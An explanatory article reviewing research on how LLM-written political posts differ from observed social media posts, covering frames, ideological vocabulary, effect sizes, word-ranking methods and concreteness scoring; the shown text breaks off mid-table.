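# How Large Language Models Distort Political Discourse: Ideology Reduced to Stereotyped Language

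## Posts, frames and ideological vocabulary

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text, which it learns to do from large amounts of existing text. People use models to draft political posts, simulate voters in research and run accounts that pose as members of the public. Compared with posts on public platforms about the same political event, posts written by models tend to name fewer people, places and specific details. They also tend to use more abstract words, such as "freedom", often in a dramatic tone, and to repeat a small set of phrases that mark a political camp. Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan (2026) reported a pattern of this kind across nine events in *The Algorithmic Caricature*. Most of the direct evidence is about as recent and mainly concerns American politics in English.

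Suppose a county board votes to close a polling place shortly before an election. One post about it might read: "Board voted 4-3 to close the Elm Street fire hall. Ortiz said turnout was low. My mom votes there and the 14 bus doesn't go to the high school." Another might read: "They are silencing our voices and attacking the foundations of our democracy. We will not back down. Stand up for justice! #ProtectTheVote." Both oppose the closure, but the first gives details specific to it, such as the vote count, the building and the bus route, while the second would fit a court ruling or a disputed recount equally well. People write posts like the second every day, and a model given the meeting minutes could produce one like the first. The finding is about proportions across thousands of posts, so no single post can confirm or refute it.

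### How a model writes a post

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given some opening text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "They are silencing our", the token "voices" has a high probability and "bus" a very low one. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process repeats about thirty times to produce a 25-word post.

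The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the first in *The Persona Selection Model*. In this phase, the model learns to continue books, news articles, computer code and web forum conversations. The resulting base model can write like many different people, because continuing a forum thread well requires it to model how the participants write and what they want. The second phase turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of one model family in *Olmo 3*. They first trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then put it through two much shorter stages. To make the version that follows instructions, they trained it further on example answers, then on pairs of contrasting answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which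 rewards outputs that pass a check.

An older pair of models shows what the second phase changes. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described asking GPT-3, a base model, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a webpage. InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that paid labelers wrote sample answers and ranked several of the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the labelers' choices, then trained GPT-3 to score well by those predictions. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the first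 phase, yet the labelers preferred a small model trained this way to an untuned one more than a hundred times its size. Preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between answers, is also a suspected cause of the wording differences.

ChatGPT and similar chatbots are instruction-tuned, so a post from one of them is an answer to a request. The software formats the exchange as a dialogue, and the model writes the assistant's turn after the user's request. Marks and colleagues propose that the second phase of training selects and refines a single character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can imitate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, a chatbot asked for a Republican voter's post produces the Assistant's imitation of a Republican voter.

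A persona prompt is a request for a model to write as a certain kind of person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types in earlier work. Some address the model directly ("You are a..."), some ask it to think of a person, and some imitate an interview. The identity may appear as a plain description, as a labelled field or only as a hint, such as the name "Ms. Garcia". Small changes in wording can alter the output considerably, so a result from one persona prompt partly reflects its wording. *CoMPosT* (2023) tests a prompt that contains no instruction. The model continues the text "[persona] user posted on Twitter: [topic] is/are", where the persona is "Republican" or "Democrat" and the topic is one of thirty politicians and social groups.

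Persona prompts can also supply the vocabulary that researchers later find in the output. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the Democrat prompt includes a belief in "social justice", and the Republican prompt includes a belief in "individual liberty, free markets, and limited government". The study did not aim to imitate posts, but a model that writes about liberty after receiving such a prompt is partly repeating its instructions, so a prompt that says only "Republican voter" is a cleaner test.

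### Frames and the words that carry them

The two posts about the polling place differ in their level of detail, and they also present the event as different kinds of problem. Communication researchers call such a presentation a frame. The political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard definition in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience) in a way that favours a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which certain civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, the rebels were condemned as atheistic aggressors, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

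A frame need not do all four jobs, and one sentence may do several. "They are silencing our voices" defines a problem, blames an unnamed "they" and condemns them in five words. The post about the fire hall has a frame too: the problem is that somebody's mother cannot make a journey, the cause is a 4-3 vote, and the post proposes no remedy. Specific details tie a post's frame to one event, but they don't make the post neutral.

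Entman noted that frames appear in a text through the presence or absence of keywords and stock phrases, so counting words can reveal them. Omission matters as much as inclusion. His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

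Political labels work similarly. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, separate a word's denotation, the things it refers to, from its connotation, the attitudes and associations that come with it. "Estate tax" and "death tax" denote the same tax, and "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" denote the same people, but each phrase implies a good part of an argument. In Entman's terms, "illegal aliens" presents a breach of the law as the problem and suggests enforcement as the remedy. "Undocumented workers" presents missing papers as the problem, identifies the people as workers, and suggests legal status as the remedy.

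A political camp's ideological vocabulary is the set of words and phrases that signal the camp or its values. For one of their test sets, Webson and colleagues defined this as words that occurred at least a hundred times in their collection and came from a single party more than 70% of the time. Even an ordinary or technical word can be partisan by such a measure. "Alien" is the term in the American immigration statute, and both parties have fought over it. In 2021, according to KQED's *Immigration Agencies Ordered Not to Use Term 'Illegal Alien'*, the Biden administration told the immigration agencies to write "undocumented noncitizen" instead. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement ordered staff to go back to "alien".

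The labels' effect on readers is less clear. He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, write that "illegal aliens" makes the group appear threatening. But when Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, varied the label in a survey experiment, the choice between "illegal" and "undocumented" immigrants had little effect on support for legalization, except among first- and second-generation immigrants, who were more supportive when the survey used "illegal". Changing the description of the policy, for instance to "amnesty", had a fairly strong effect. The labels' weak effect fits Entman's warning that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its audience. A post full of partisan labels may therefore clearly identify its supposed author's camp but persuade almost nobody.

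### Lean, persuasiveness and distortion

Much of the research on models and politics concerns lean, meaning which side a model favours. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave eight models the statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. They scored each model from −1, for accepting every left-wing statement and rejecting every right-wing one, to +1 for the reverse. On economic questions all eight scored between −0.57 and −0.92. Critics of the questionnaire say that its forced choices are artificial and its results unstable, and lean does depend on the task. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) asked seven models to choose between paired left and right statements, and GPT-4o chose the left one 98% of the time. But when it wrote news articles from sets of interview statements, 47% of the articles leaned right. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) uses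 material closer to ordinary political talk, measuring how models respond to 4,600 posts from politicians in 23 countries. There too, a model's stance could change with the prompt.

*Whose Side Are You On?* cites experiments in which generated messages shifted political attitudes. Persuading readers doesn't show that the messages resemble what people write, and neither does seeming authentic to them. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) showed a cross-section of the British public answers to questions from a broadcast debate programme, some from the real panel members and some from models impersonating them. People judged the generated answers more authentic and more relevant than the real ones. These judgments reflect what people expect a politician to sound like, which may differ from how politicians talk.

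A model distorts a political position when it words that position differently from the people who hold it. Detecting this requires a sample of what those people wrote, so neither a questionnaire nor a persuasion experiment can do it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared the writing of simulated Twitter users with that of real ones. The model overused politically charged hashtags when it wrote as Democrats and as Republicans, slightly more so for Republicans.

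A model could be politically balanced and still reduce both parties to stereotypes. For example, it might write 500 posts for each party about a change to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with equal skill and warmth, but have every Democrat write about justice and every Republican about freedom. If many of the real party members were writing about the price of one drug or a clinic that stopped answering the phone, the model would severely distort their posts despite having no lean. A model that sides with the left whenever asked could also reproduce both parties' posts faithfully. Removing a model's lean would therefore not by itself fix its stereotyped wording.

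### Observed posts and the size of a difference

Testing for distortion requires posts to compare against, but nobody can be sure who wrote the posts on a public platform. Some come from automated accounts, some are campaign texts that supporters pasted, and some were written with a model's help. Gunjan and colleagues therefore call the posts they collected "observed" rather than "human", and that term is worth keeping.

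If a fifth of the observed posts came from models that write just like the one under test, the measured gap between the average generated post and the average observed post would be only four fifths of the true gap between generated and human writing. Distortion would therefore look smaller than it is. Cruder automation can have other effects. For example, an account that repeats one hashtag a thousand times makes the observed posts look more repetitive than people are. Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are less likely to have been written by such models, but they may still come from cruder bots.

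Researchers often express the size of such a gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values:

d = (generated average − observed average) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average, and "pooled" means combined across the two groups. If observed posts name two people on average, generated posts name one, and the pooled standard deviation is 2, then d is −0.5. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same difference would give a d of −2, and the two groups would overlap much less. By convention, a d of 0.2 in either direction counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

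Gunjan and colleagues computed sentiment scores for posts about the 2024 American election, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Observed posts averaged 0.067, with a standard deviation of 0.528, and generated posts averaged −0.412, with a standard deviation of 0.448. Dividing the difference of −0.479 by the pooled standard deviation of about 0.49 gives a d of −0.98. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen generated post would be more negative than a randomly chosen observed one about three times in four. This is a rough guide, because sentiment scores rarely follow a bell curve.

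The measure is useful because collections of posts are now so large that almost any difference, however small, is statistically significant. But it compares only averages. If every generated post had exactly 25 words, and observed posts ranged from 3 to 200 words with an average of 25, d would be zero even though the two collections would be easy to tell apart.

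## Observed and generated posts compared across nine events

Gunjan and colleagues collected 1,222,470 observed posts about nine political events, used ChatGPT to generate 566,936 more about the same events, and compared the two groups event by event. They concluded that individual generated posts are fluent but that, as a group, they vary less than real people's posts. Some parts of that conclusion have much better support than others.

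### The two collections

The nine events are mostly American. They include the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2020 Black Lives Matter (BLM) protests against police violence, the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 ("Jan 6"), the 2022 midterm elections, and a shooting in Utah in 2025. The other two are *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court ruling that overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion, and the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. YouTube posts about the war make up almost half of all the observed posts, while the Utah shooting contributes only 5,257. Five of the observed collections come only from Twitter. The Jan 6 collection combines posts from Twitter and Telegram, a messaging service with public channels, and the two presidential election collections combine posts from Twitter, Telegram and Reddit.

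Gunjan and colleagues found observed posts by searching for hashtags and keywords specific to each event, including politicians' names, slogans, institutions and places. They produced generated posts by giving ChatGPT a description of the event and asking for posts in the style of social media. They did this between March 2025 and May 2026 with versions they list as "ChatGPT 4/5.5", at the default settings of the chat interface. Some prompts also assigned a political role or a role in the event. None of the prompts contained observed posts for the model to use as examples.

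The researchers then removed malformed and duplicate outputs. This is ordinary cleaning, but removing duplicates hides one kind of repetition, because a post that ChatGPT wrote fifty times would count only once.

The observed and generated posts match only by event. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a closer match in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They gave nine openly available models real messages from X (formerly Twitter), Bluesky and Reddit and asked for a one-sentence reply in the style of a particular user, so each generated reply could be compared with a human reply to the same message. In the nine-event study, an observed post may be part of an argument or a reply to a joke, while a generated post responds to a request for a post about the event. These different contexts may explain part of any difference between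 the posts.

The observed and generated posts also differ in timing. Someone who posted about the protests in June 2020 was reacting to that day's news. ChatGPT wrote about them up to six years later, probably after training on many summaries and retrospectives. For the Iran war, which began shortly before the generation period ended, the model may have had little information beyond the description in the prompt. In both cases it lacked the small facts circulating on the day, and a person without those facts might also write in generalities. Giving the model a few news reports from the same day would show how much of the missing detail comes from missing information.

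### The four dimensions and the Caricature Gap

Gunjan and colleagues compare the collections on four dimensions. They measure emotional intensity by each post's sentiment and toxicity scores, and structural regularity by its word count and share of punctuation. "Lexical-ideological framing" refers to the words that distinguish one collection from the other. "Cross-event dependency" is how much the differences on the other three dimensions vary between events, so it requires no further measurement of the posts.

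The sentiment scores come from VADER, a program that looks up words in a rated dictionary and adjusts the total using five rules for grammar and emphasis. When Hutto and Gilbert (2014) tested it on tweets, it classified sentiment more accurately than individual human raters did. But because it scores individual words, "attack" counts as negative even in a flat report of what happened. If a prompt describes "the Capitol attack" and the model repeats the phrase, its posts will score as more negative than posts that say "Jan 6", even if both express the same feeling. The toxicity scores come from toxic-bert, a classifier that rates hostile language from 0 to 1.

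To summarise a difference, the researchers define the Caricature Gap:

Caricature Gap = |generated average − observed average|

For sentiment in the 2024 election, the gap is about 0.48. The gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which collection scored higher. It also ignores how much individual posts vary, and accounting for that variation can change the ranking of events. Observed posts about the midterms averaged 54.75 words and generated ones 23.36, a gap of about 31 words. For COVID-19 the gap was less than 8 words. But lengths in the observed midterm collection varied so widely that Cohen's d was only −0.44, compared with −0.76 for COVID-19. The midterms therefore have the largest length difference in words, while COVID-19 has the largest by Cohen's d, and the paper names each of them as the largest in different places.

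The "Caricature Gap" formula also does not specifically measure caricature. A caricature exaggerates what sets a group apart, but the gap is just as large when the generated posts are blander than the originals.

### Sentiment and toxicity

The table gives averages for five of the events, with the observed figure before the generated one. A positive d means the generated posts scored higher.

| Event | Sentiment | d | Toxicity | d | Words per post | d |
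|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 election | 0.067 / −0.412 | −0.98 | 0.082 / 0.313 | 0.82 | 35.0 / 21.8 | −0.28 |
| Jan 6 | −0.017 / −0.382 | −0.85 | 0.095 / 0.188 | 0.38 | 23.4 / 22.3 | −0.03 |
| BLM protests | −0.077 / −0.285 | −0.46 | 0.154 / 0.002 | −0.75 | 25.9 / 22.0 | −0.36 |
| *Dobbs* | 0.053 / 0.154 | 0.22 | 0.093 / 0.003 | −0.59 | 26.2 / 26.8 | 0.06 |
| COVID-19 | 0.078 / 0.015 | −0.14 | 0.026 / 0.005 | −0.27 | 28.2 / 20.6 | −0.76 |

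Generated posts were more negative than observed posts in every event except *Dobbs*. Gunjan and colleagues suggest that their prompts for that event used a formal, legal register, which the model carried over into its posts. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the wording of a prompt can reverse the direction of the sentiment difference.

Other research supports that caution. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave four models thousands of real Twitter and Reddit posts about climate change. In one task the models replied to the posts, and in the other they continued them as if they were the author. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each text. All four models softened negative emotion, often to neutral. Whichever emotion a post expressed, more than half of the replies from Gemma, Google's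 open model, were neutral. When Gemma continued angry posts, only 34% of the continuations stayed angry. The two studies needn't conflict, since a grim tone suits an invented public reaction to a crisis better than it suits a reply to someone. Together they don't support a general rule that models write more negatively than people.

Average toxicity across the nine events was similar in observed posts (0.082) and generated posts (0.079) because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Generated posts about the 2024 election were nearly four times as toxic as observed ones, and those about Jan 6 were about twice as toxic. Generated posts were also more toxic for the midterms and the 2020 election, but the differences were smaller. For the other five events, generated posts were less toxic. Those about the BLM protests contained almost no hostility, with an average toxicity of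 0.002 (standard deviation 0.005), compared with 0.154 (standard deviation 0.288) in observed posts.

Gunjan and colleagues hypothesize that ChatGPT's safety training affects subjects differently, so the model may overdo the adversarial language of elections while leaving out the raw anger of protests. The prompts could also explain the difference. Some assigned a political role, but the paper doesn't report which events these were used for. If the election prompts assigned partisan roles and the protest prompts assigned none, the roles alone could produce much of the reversal. Running every event both with and without a role would separate the two explanations. Either way, a single toxicity threshold would be a poor way for a platform to detect generated posts, since on some subjects they are more polite than real ones.

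The researchers also report that sentiment varies less among generated posts than among observed ones, a sign that the model produces a narrower range of reactions. This is true for eight of the nine events. For the BLM protests, the standard deviation was 0.558 in observed posts and 0.307 in generated ones. For Jan 6, the generated posts varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.441 compared with 0.411 in observed posts, although a caption in the paper describes the tighter clustering as consistent across all nine events.

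### Post length and the mixture of platforms

Observed posts averaged 32 words and generated posts averaged 23. Length varied about five times as much among observed posts, with a standard deviation of 55.9 words compared with 11.3 for generated posts. Gunjan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model defaults to a standard length whatever the event.

Much of the fivefold figure probably reflects where the posts came from. Twitter limited most posts to 280 characters, while Reddit and Telegram allow much longer ones. Combining posts from these platforms produces a wide spread of lengths, even if all the posts on each platform are about the same length. When asked for a post in the style of social media, ChatGPT wrote something the length of a tweet.

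The events with observed posts from Twitter alone allow a fairer comparison. The observed spread was 1.8 times the generated spread for the BLM protests, 1.6 times for COVID-19 and 1.3 times for *Dobbs*, compared with about seven times for each presidential election and nearly fourteen times for Jan 6. The Utah shooting and midterm collections are also labeled as Twitter posts, and their ratios are 2.5 and 9.2. The observed midterm posts average 55 words, but a 280-character tweet holds about 50 words at most in ordinary English, so that collection probably contains posts from elsewhere or threads joined together.

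The researchers' own check gave a similar figure. Because a few very long posts can inflate a standard deviation, they also computed the interquartile range, the difference in length between the post a quarter of the way up the length ranking and the post three quarters of the way up. It was 26 words for observed posts and 15 for generated ones, a ratio of 1.7. Generated posts do vary less in length, even on a single platform, but the difference is closer to twofold than fivefold. The researchers also report that punctuation and sentence completion are more regular in generated posts, but they present this result only as a chart.

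### Does the type of event matter?

Gunjan and colleagues expected the differences between observed and generated posts to depend on how people discuss an event. Events centered on institutions such as courts and election authorities tend to prompt formal, fairly uniform discussion, which a model should imitate well. The model should do worse on protests and shootings, which develop quickly and without central direction, so people write about them in more varied and colloquial ways.

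The small sentiment gaps for *Dobbs* (0.10) and COVID-19 (0.06) fit this expectation, but the gaps for the elections do not. The 2024 election has the largest gap of the nine events, at 0.48, and the 2020 election has the second largest, at 0.37. The BLM protests and the Utah shooting were expected to have the largest gaps, but theirs are 0.21 and 0.23.

The classification also shifts. The researchers first give elections as an example of institutional events, though they rate the expected variety of posts about the 2024 election as high. When they interpret the results, they group election discussion with the fast, decentralised cases. They attribute the negligible difference in average length for Jan 6 to the event's formal, institutional register, but elsewhere they describe discussion of it as highly polarised and adversarial. An explanation this flexible could fit almost any ranking.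 The researchers call the analysis descriptive and say that nine events are too few to test the explanation.

Across the nine events, average sentiment ranged from −0.18 to 0.08 in observed posts and from −0.47 to 0.15 in generated posts. The gap between them therefore varied mainly because ChatGPT's tone changed much more from event to event than the public's did. This suggests that something in the prompts affected ChatGPT's tone, but the study doesn't show whether it was the subject, the description or the assigned role.

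### Robustness checks

Gunjan and colleagues checked whether unequal numbers of observed and generated posts, or repeated posts, could have produced their results. With 1,500 observed and 1,500 generated posts for each event, the sentiment and toxicity gaps stayed the same. Removing duplicate texts typically changed the gaps by less than 0.005, so copied hashtags and repeated outputs do not explain the differences in tone.

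The equal-size check is not fully independent of the main results, which appear to come from a sample of the same size. The 95% confidence interval for the 2024 sentiment difference runs from −0.514 to −0.442, the width that roughly 1,500 posts on each side would give. With all 277,669 posts about that election, the interval would be about a tenth as wide. If the other events are similar, the main results use about 27,000 posts, not 1.8 million. That is still ample for differences of this size, but the large total adds little to their reliability.

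The overall averages also have a small flaw. They match the averages of the individual events only if the observed average omits the Iran war and the generated average omits the 2020 election. Including all nine events in both would change the sentiment gap from 0.233 to 0.227, which hardly affects that result.

None of these checks varies the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that different prompts, settings or personas might change the size of the gaps. Pagan and colleagues measured the effect of such changes, mostly with small models. They trained a classifier to tell generated replies from human ones, where 50% accuracy would be guessing. Adding only a description of the user to a plain request made almost no difference, and accuracy never fell below 85%. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 points for most models, and adding relevant earlier posts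 by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.

Better prompts can narrow the gap considerably, but even the best combinations left the classifier well above chance. Toxicity, scored with the same program as in the nine-event study, remained one of the most useful clues, and it became more important on Twitter and Reddit as other differences shrank. Replies that were harder to detect were also somewhat less similar in meaning to what the person had actually written. ChatGPT received no examples in the nine-event study, so those figures reflect its performance with very little help, which may also be how a hurried campaign volunteer would use it.

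### Finding the distinctive words

The claim that generated posts prefer abstract and dramatic language to names and particulars depends on finding words that are typical of one collection and not the other. Raw counts won't do, because "the" would top both lists. Gunjan and colleagues used TF-IDF, which stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It multiplies how often a word occurs in a document by a weight that falls as more documents contain the word:

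TF-IDF = (share of the document's words) × ln(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

Such scores, which search engines have long used to find what a page is about, work less well for comparing two groups. The counts below are invented for 100,000 words each of observed and generated posts about the closure of the polling place, with each collection treated as one long document.

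| Word | Observed count | Generated count | Higher TF-IDF (× 100,000) | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 4,950 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| democracy | 60 | 240 | 0 | 1.38 | 9.6 |
| Ortiz | 90 | 10 | 0 | −2.15 | −6.6 |
| gazebo | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.20 | −1.5 |

"Democracy" is four times as common in the generated posts as in the observed ones, and "Ortiz" is nine times as common in the observed posts. Both words score zero because each occurs in both documents, and ln(2/2) is 0. The only word with a nonzero score is "gazebo", which four people happened to mention and which doesn't occur in the generated posts.

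Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found the same failure in US senators' speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. This form of TF-IDF ranked "bankruptcy" among the most Democratic words because Democrats used it and Republicans never did. The word came from an amendment meant to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy. It was relevant to the debate but did not define the Democratic position.

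They recommend a method based on log-odds. The odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words. The log-odds ratio compares the odds in the two collections, and a small addition to each count, here 0.5, prevents division by zero. In simplified form, for a word that occurs g times among G generated words and o times among O observed words:

log-odds ratio = ln[(g + 0.5) / (G − g)] − ln[(o + 0.5) / (O − o)]

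z = log-odds ratio / √[1/(g + 0.5) + 1/(o + 0.5)]

A positive value means the word is more typical of the generated posts. "Gazebo" still has the most extreme log-odds in the table. Dividing by the uncertainty corrects this. "Gazebo" occurs only four times, so its z is just −1.5, which falls short of the usual threshold of ±1.96, while "democracy" and "Ortiz" pass it easily.

When Monroe and colleagues applied z-scores to the abortion speeches, the highest-ranked words showed how each party framed the issue. Republicans spoke about the baby and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about the woman and her right to choose. Some common words, such as "the" and "of", still ranked too high. The researchers then based the amount added to each word's count on how often senators used the word across many topics, instead of adding a fixed amount, so common words needed stronger evidence to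 count as partisan. "Brutal" and "alive" replaced such words on the Republican list. The researchers also ran a related method on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties had nothing to disagree about, and found almost no partisan words. A similar control for generated posts would compare two random halves of the observed collection, which should produce almost no distinctive words.

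TF-IDF works better if each post counts as a separate document. "Democracy" and "Ortiz" would then both rank above "gazebo", though the scores would still have no measure of uncertainty. Gunjan and colleagues write that they ranked single words and two-word phrases, but they don't specify which version of TF-IDF they used. They present the results in nine charts, one for each event, without effect sizes. In their summary of the charts, they add colloquial references to the features of observed posts and give the direction of the differences but not their size. They also judged which words were abstract by reading the lists themselves, although ratings of word concreteness exist for this purpose.

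Gunjan and colleagues collected observed posts by searching for politicians, places and hashtags, so those posts were bound to be rich in them. This could have created part of the contrast with generated posts. Suppose 30% of people's posts about the polling place mentioned Ortiz, and 30% of generated posts did too. A search for "Ortiz" would return only posts that mentioned him, and the model would then seem to underuse his name. But the search terms also included slogans and campaign vocabulary, which should have made the observed posts look more ideological. The search therefore can't easily explain why ideological language stood out in the generated posts.

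The prompts might explain it instead, since a model may repeat words from its instructions. Researchers could test this by removing the search terms and the prompts' wording from both collections and ranking the remaining words by z-score. Gunjan and colleagues don't report such a test, and without it they cannot separate the model's own word choices from the words they supplied.

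## Abstract words in place of names and particulars

Gunjan and colleagues decided by eye which words in their lists were abstract. Measuring abstraction requires a definition, because in everyday use "abstract" covers several properties of language that can vary independently.

Concreteness is the degree to which a word refers to something people can perceive, so "clinic" is concrete and "access" is abstract. Specificity is how narrow an expression's meaning is. "Building", "clinic" and "the Elm Street clinic" are all concrete, but each could refer to fewer places than the one before. Formality depends on the setting an expression suits, so "physician" is more formal than "doc", although both can refer to the same person. Nominalisation means forming a noun from a verb or adjective. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples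 "commitment" from "commit" and "flexibility" from "flexible".

Rewriting "they closed the clinic" as "the closure of healthcare access" changes all four properties. The noun "closure" replaces the verb "closed", so the writer can drop "they" and avoid saying who made the decision. "Healthcare access" replaces a visible building with an abstraction that could also mean a pharmacy or an insurance plan. The new phrase is also more formal. These properties can change separately. "The closure of the clinic" turns the verb into a noun but keeps the building, while "they shut that place" is informal and fairly concrete but not at all specific.

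Political vocabulary is full of expressions that are abstract in one sense and not in another.

| Expression | Can people perceive it? | How narrow is the reference? | Formal? | Nominalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "freedom" | No | Very broad | Neutral | Yes, from "free" |
| "the Court" | The building and the judges, but not the institution | One court, in a post about *Dobbs* | Fairly | No |
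| "#MAGA" | No | One political movement | No | No |
| "the Inflation Reduction Act" | Only as a printed text | One law | Yes | The name contains two |

The Inflation Reduction Act is a single American law from 2022, so a post that names it is highly specific. But a program that scores individual words would rate the post as more abstract because it contains "inflation" and "reduction". The hashtag "#MAGA", from Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", is also specific because it refers to one movement, but a supporter could add it to a post about any of the nine events. Here, a post is particular when its details tie it to one event. Specificity is the closest measure of this, but researchers have mostly measured concreteness, for which a ready-made list of ratings exists.

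### Scoring concreteness

The usual ratings, or norms, come from a 2014 study by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert and colleagues. More than 4,000 people rated English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), according to Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*. The list covers 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions. *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (2023) scores a sentence by averaging the ratings of its words:

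concreteness = (sum of the word ratings) / (number of rated words)

The program described in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) goes through the text in order, looking up each pair of words as a two-word expression and then single words. It drops any word that is not on the list.

Take two invented posts about the clinic:

- "Ortiz closed the Elm Street clinic over a roof leak. smh" ("smh" stands for "shaking my head")
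- "This closure attacks our freedom and dignity. We demand justice!"

The table leaves out small words such as "the" and "our" to keep the sums short. Its ratings are illustrative, not the published ones, though the published rating for "roof" is above 4.5.

| Detailed post | Rating | General post | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| close | 3.0 | closure | 2.6 |
| Elm | 4.9 | attack | 3.6 |
| Street | 4.8 | freedom | 2.2 |
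| clinic | 4.6 | dignity | 1.8 |
| roof | 4.8 | demand | 2.4 |
| leak | 4.2 | justice | 1.8 |
| Ortiz, smh | dropped | | |
| **Average** | 26.3 / 6 = **4.38** | **Average** | 14.4 / 6 = **2.40** |

The detailed post rightly scores almost two points higher, but partly for the wrong reasons. "Ortiz" is its most informative word, yet deleting the name would not change the score of 4.38. "Elm" is rated as a tree, although here it names a street. If the clinic were on Liberty Street, and "liberty" had a rating of 2.0, the score would fall to 3.90 even though the address would be just as exact.

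Slang causes similar errors. The program drops new abbreviations like "smh" and scores familiar words in their ordinary sense, so it counts "that ruling is garbage" as a remark about physical waste. Irony can also cause errors. "Thanks for the freedom to drive 40 miles to a nurse" is a precise complaint, but the word "freedom" lowers its score.

Figurative language can make concreteness ratings misleading, and this may matter most for political posts. Ghosh and Jiang point out that "window" is abstract in "a small window of opportunity", and that "the church" in "the church joined the movement" refers to people, not a building. The same is true of "the Court" in "The Court took away our rights." The post "They pulled up the ladder and slammed the window on democracy" averages 3.86, with ratings of 3.8 for "pull", 4.9 for "ladder", 4.0 for "slam", 4.8 for "window" and 1.8 for "democracy".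 That average is much closer to the detailed post's than to the general one's, although the post gives no detail about any event. For most literal uses, a word's rating in isolation agrees well with its concreteness in context, so the ratings are more trustworthy for plain reports than for slogans.

Missing words would matter less if they were missing at random. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), the norms covered more than 85% of the words in a set of policies. Coverage is likely to be lower for social media posts, which contain more names, hashtags and misspellings. These words supposedly distinguish observed posts from generated ones, so dropping them could hide a real difference.

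The mix of nouns and verbs also affects the average. Ghosh and Jiang calculate that nouns on the list average 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49, so a writer who uses more nouns may score as more concrete without mentioning anything more tangible. Nouns and verbs can also move in opposite directions, and a single average could hide both changes. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) found this pattern in stories from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When GPT-2 could choose only among the few most likely next words, its nouns were more concrete than those in human stories and its verbs were less concrete.

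Counting names directly avoids some of these problems. Named-entity recognition software labels the names of people, places and organisations in a text. It should find "Ortiz" and "Elm Street" in the detailed post and nothing in the general one. It can miss nicknames, lower-case names and names inside hashtags, but its errors differ from those of the norms, so the two measures work well together.

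### Nouns and nominalisations in generated text

The best evidence that models write in a more nominal style covers many kinds of writing, not just politics. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024), published in *PNAS* in February 2025, used 12,000 English texts of six types: academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and television and film scripts. Six models each received roughly the first 500 words of every text and wrote the next 500. The instruction-tuned models were asked to match the original's style, tone and diction, while the base models just continued the text. The researchers could then compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next.

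This is a much stricter test than asking for a post about an event, because the model has 500 words of the author's own style to copy. After the researchers removed refusals and very short answers, 8,290 texts had usable continuations from all six models. Software counted 66 grammatical and stylistic features in each one. The table shows how often five of these features appeared for three models, as percentages of the human rate.

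| Feature | Human rate per 1,000 words | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominalisations | 14.6 | 214% | 151% | 91% |
| Other nouns | 240.6 | 103% | 95% | 94% |
| Contractions ("can't") | 18.1 | 60% | 139% | 129% |
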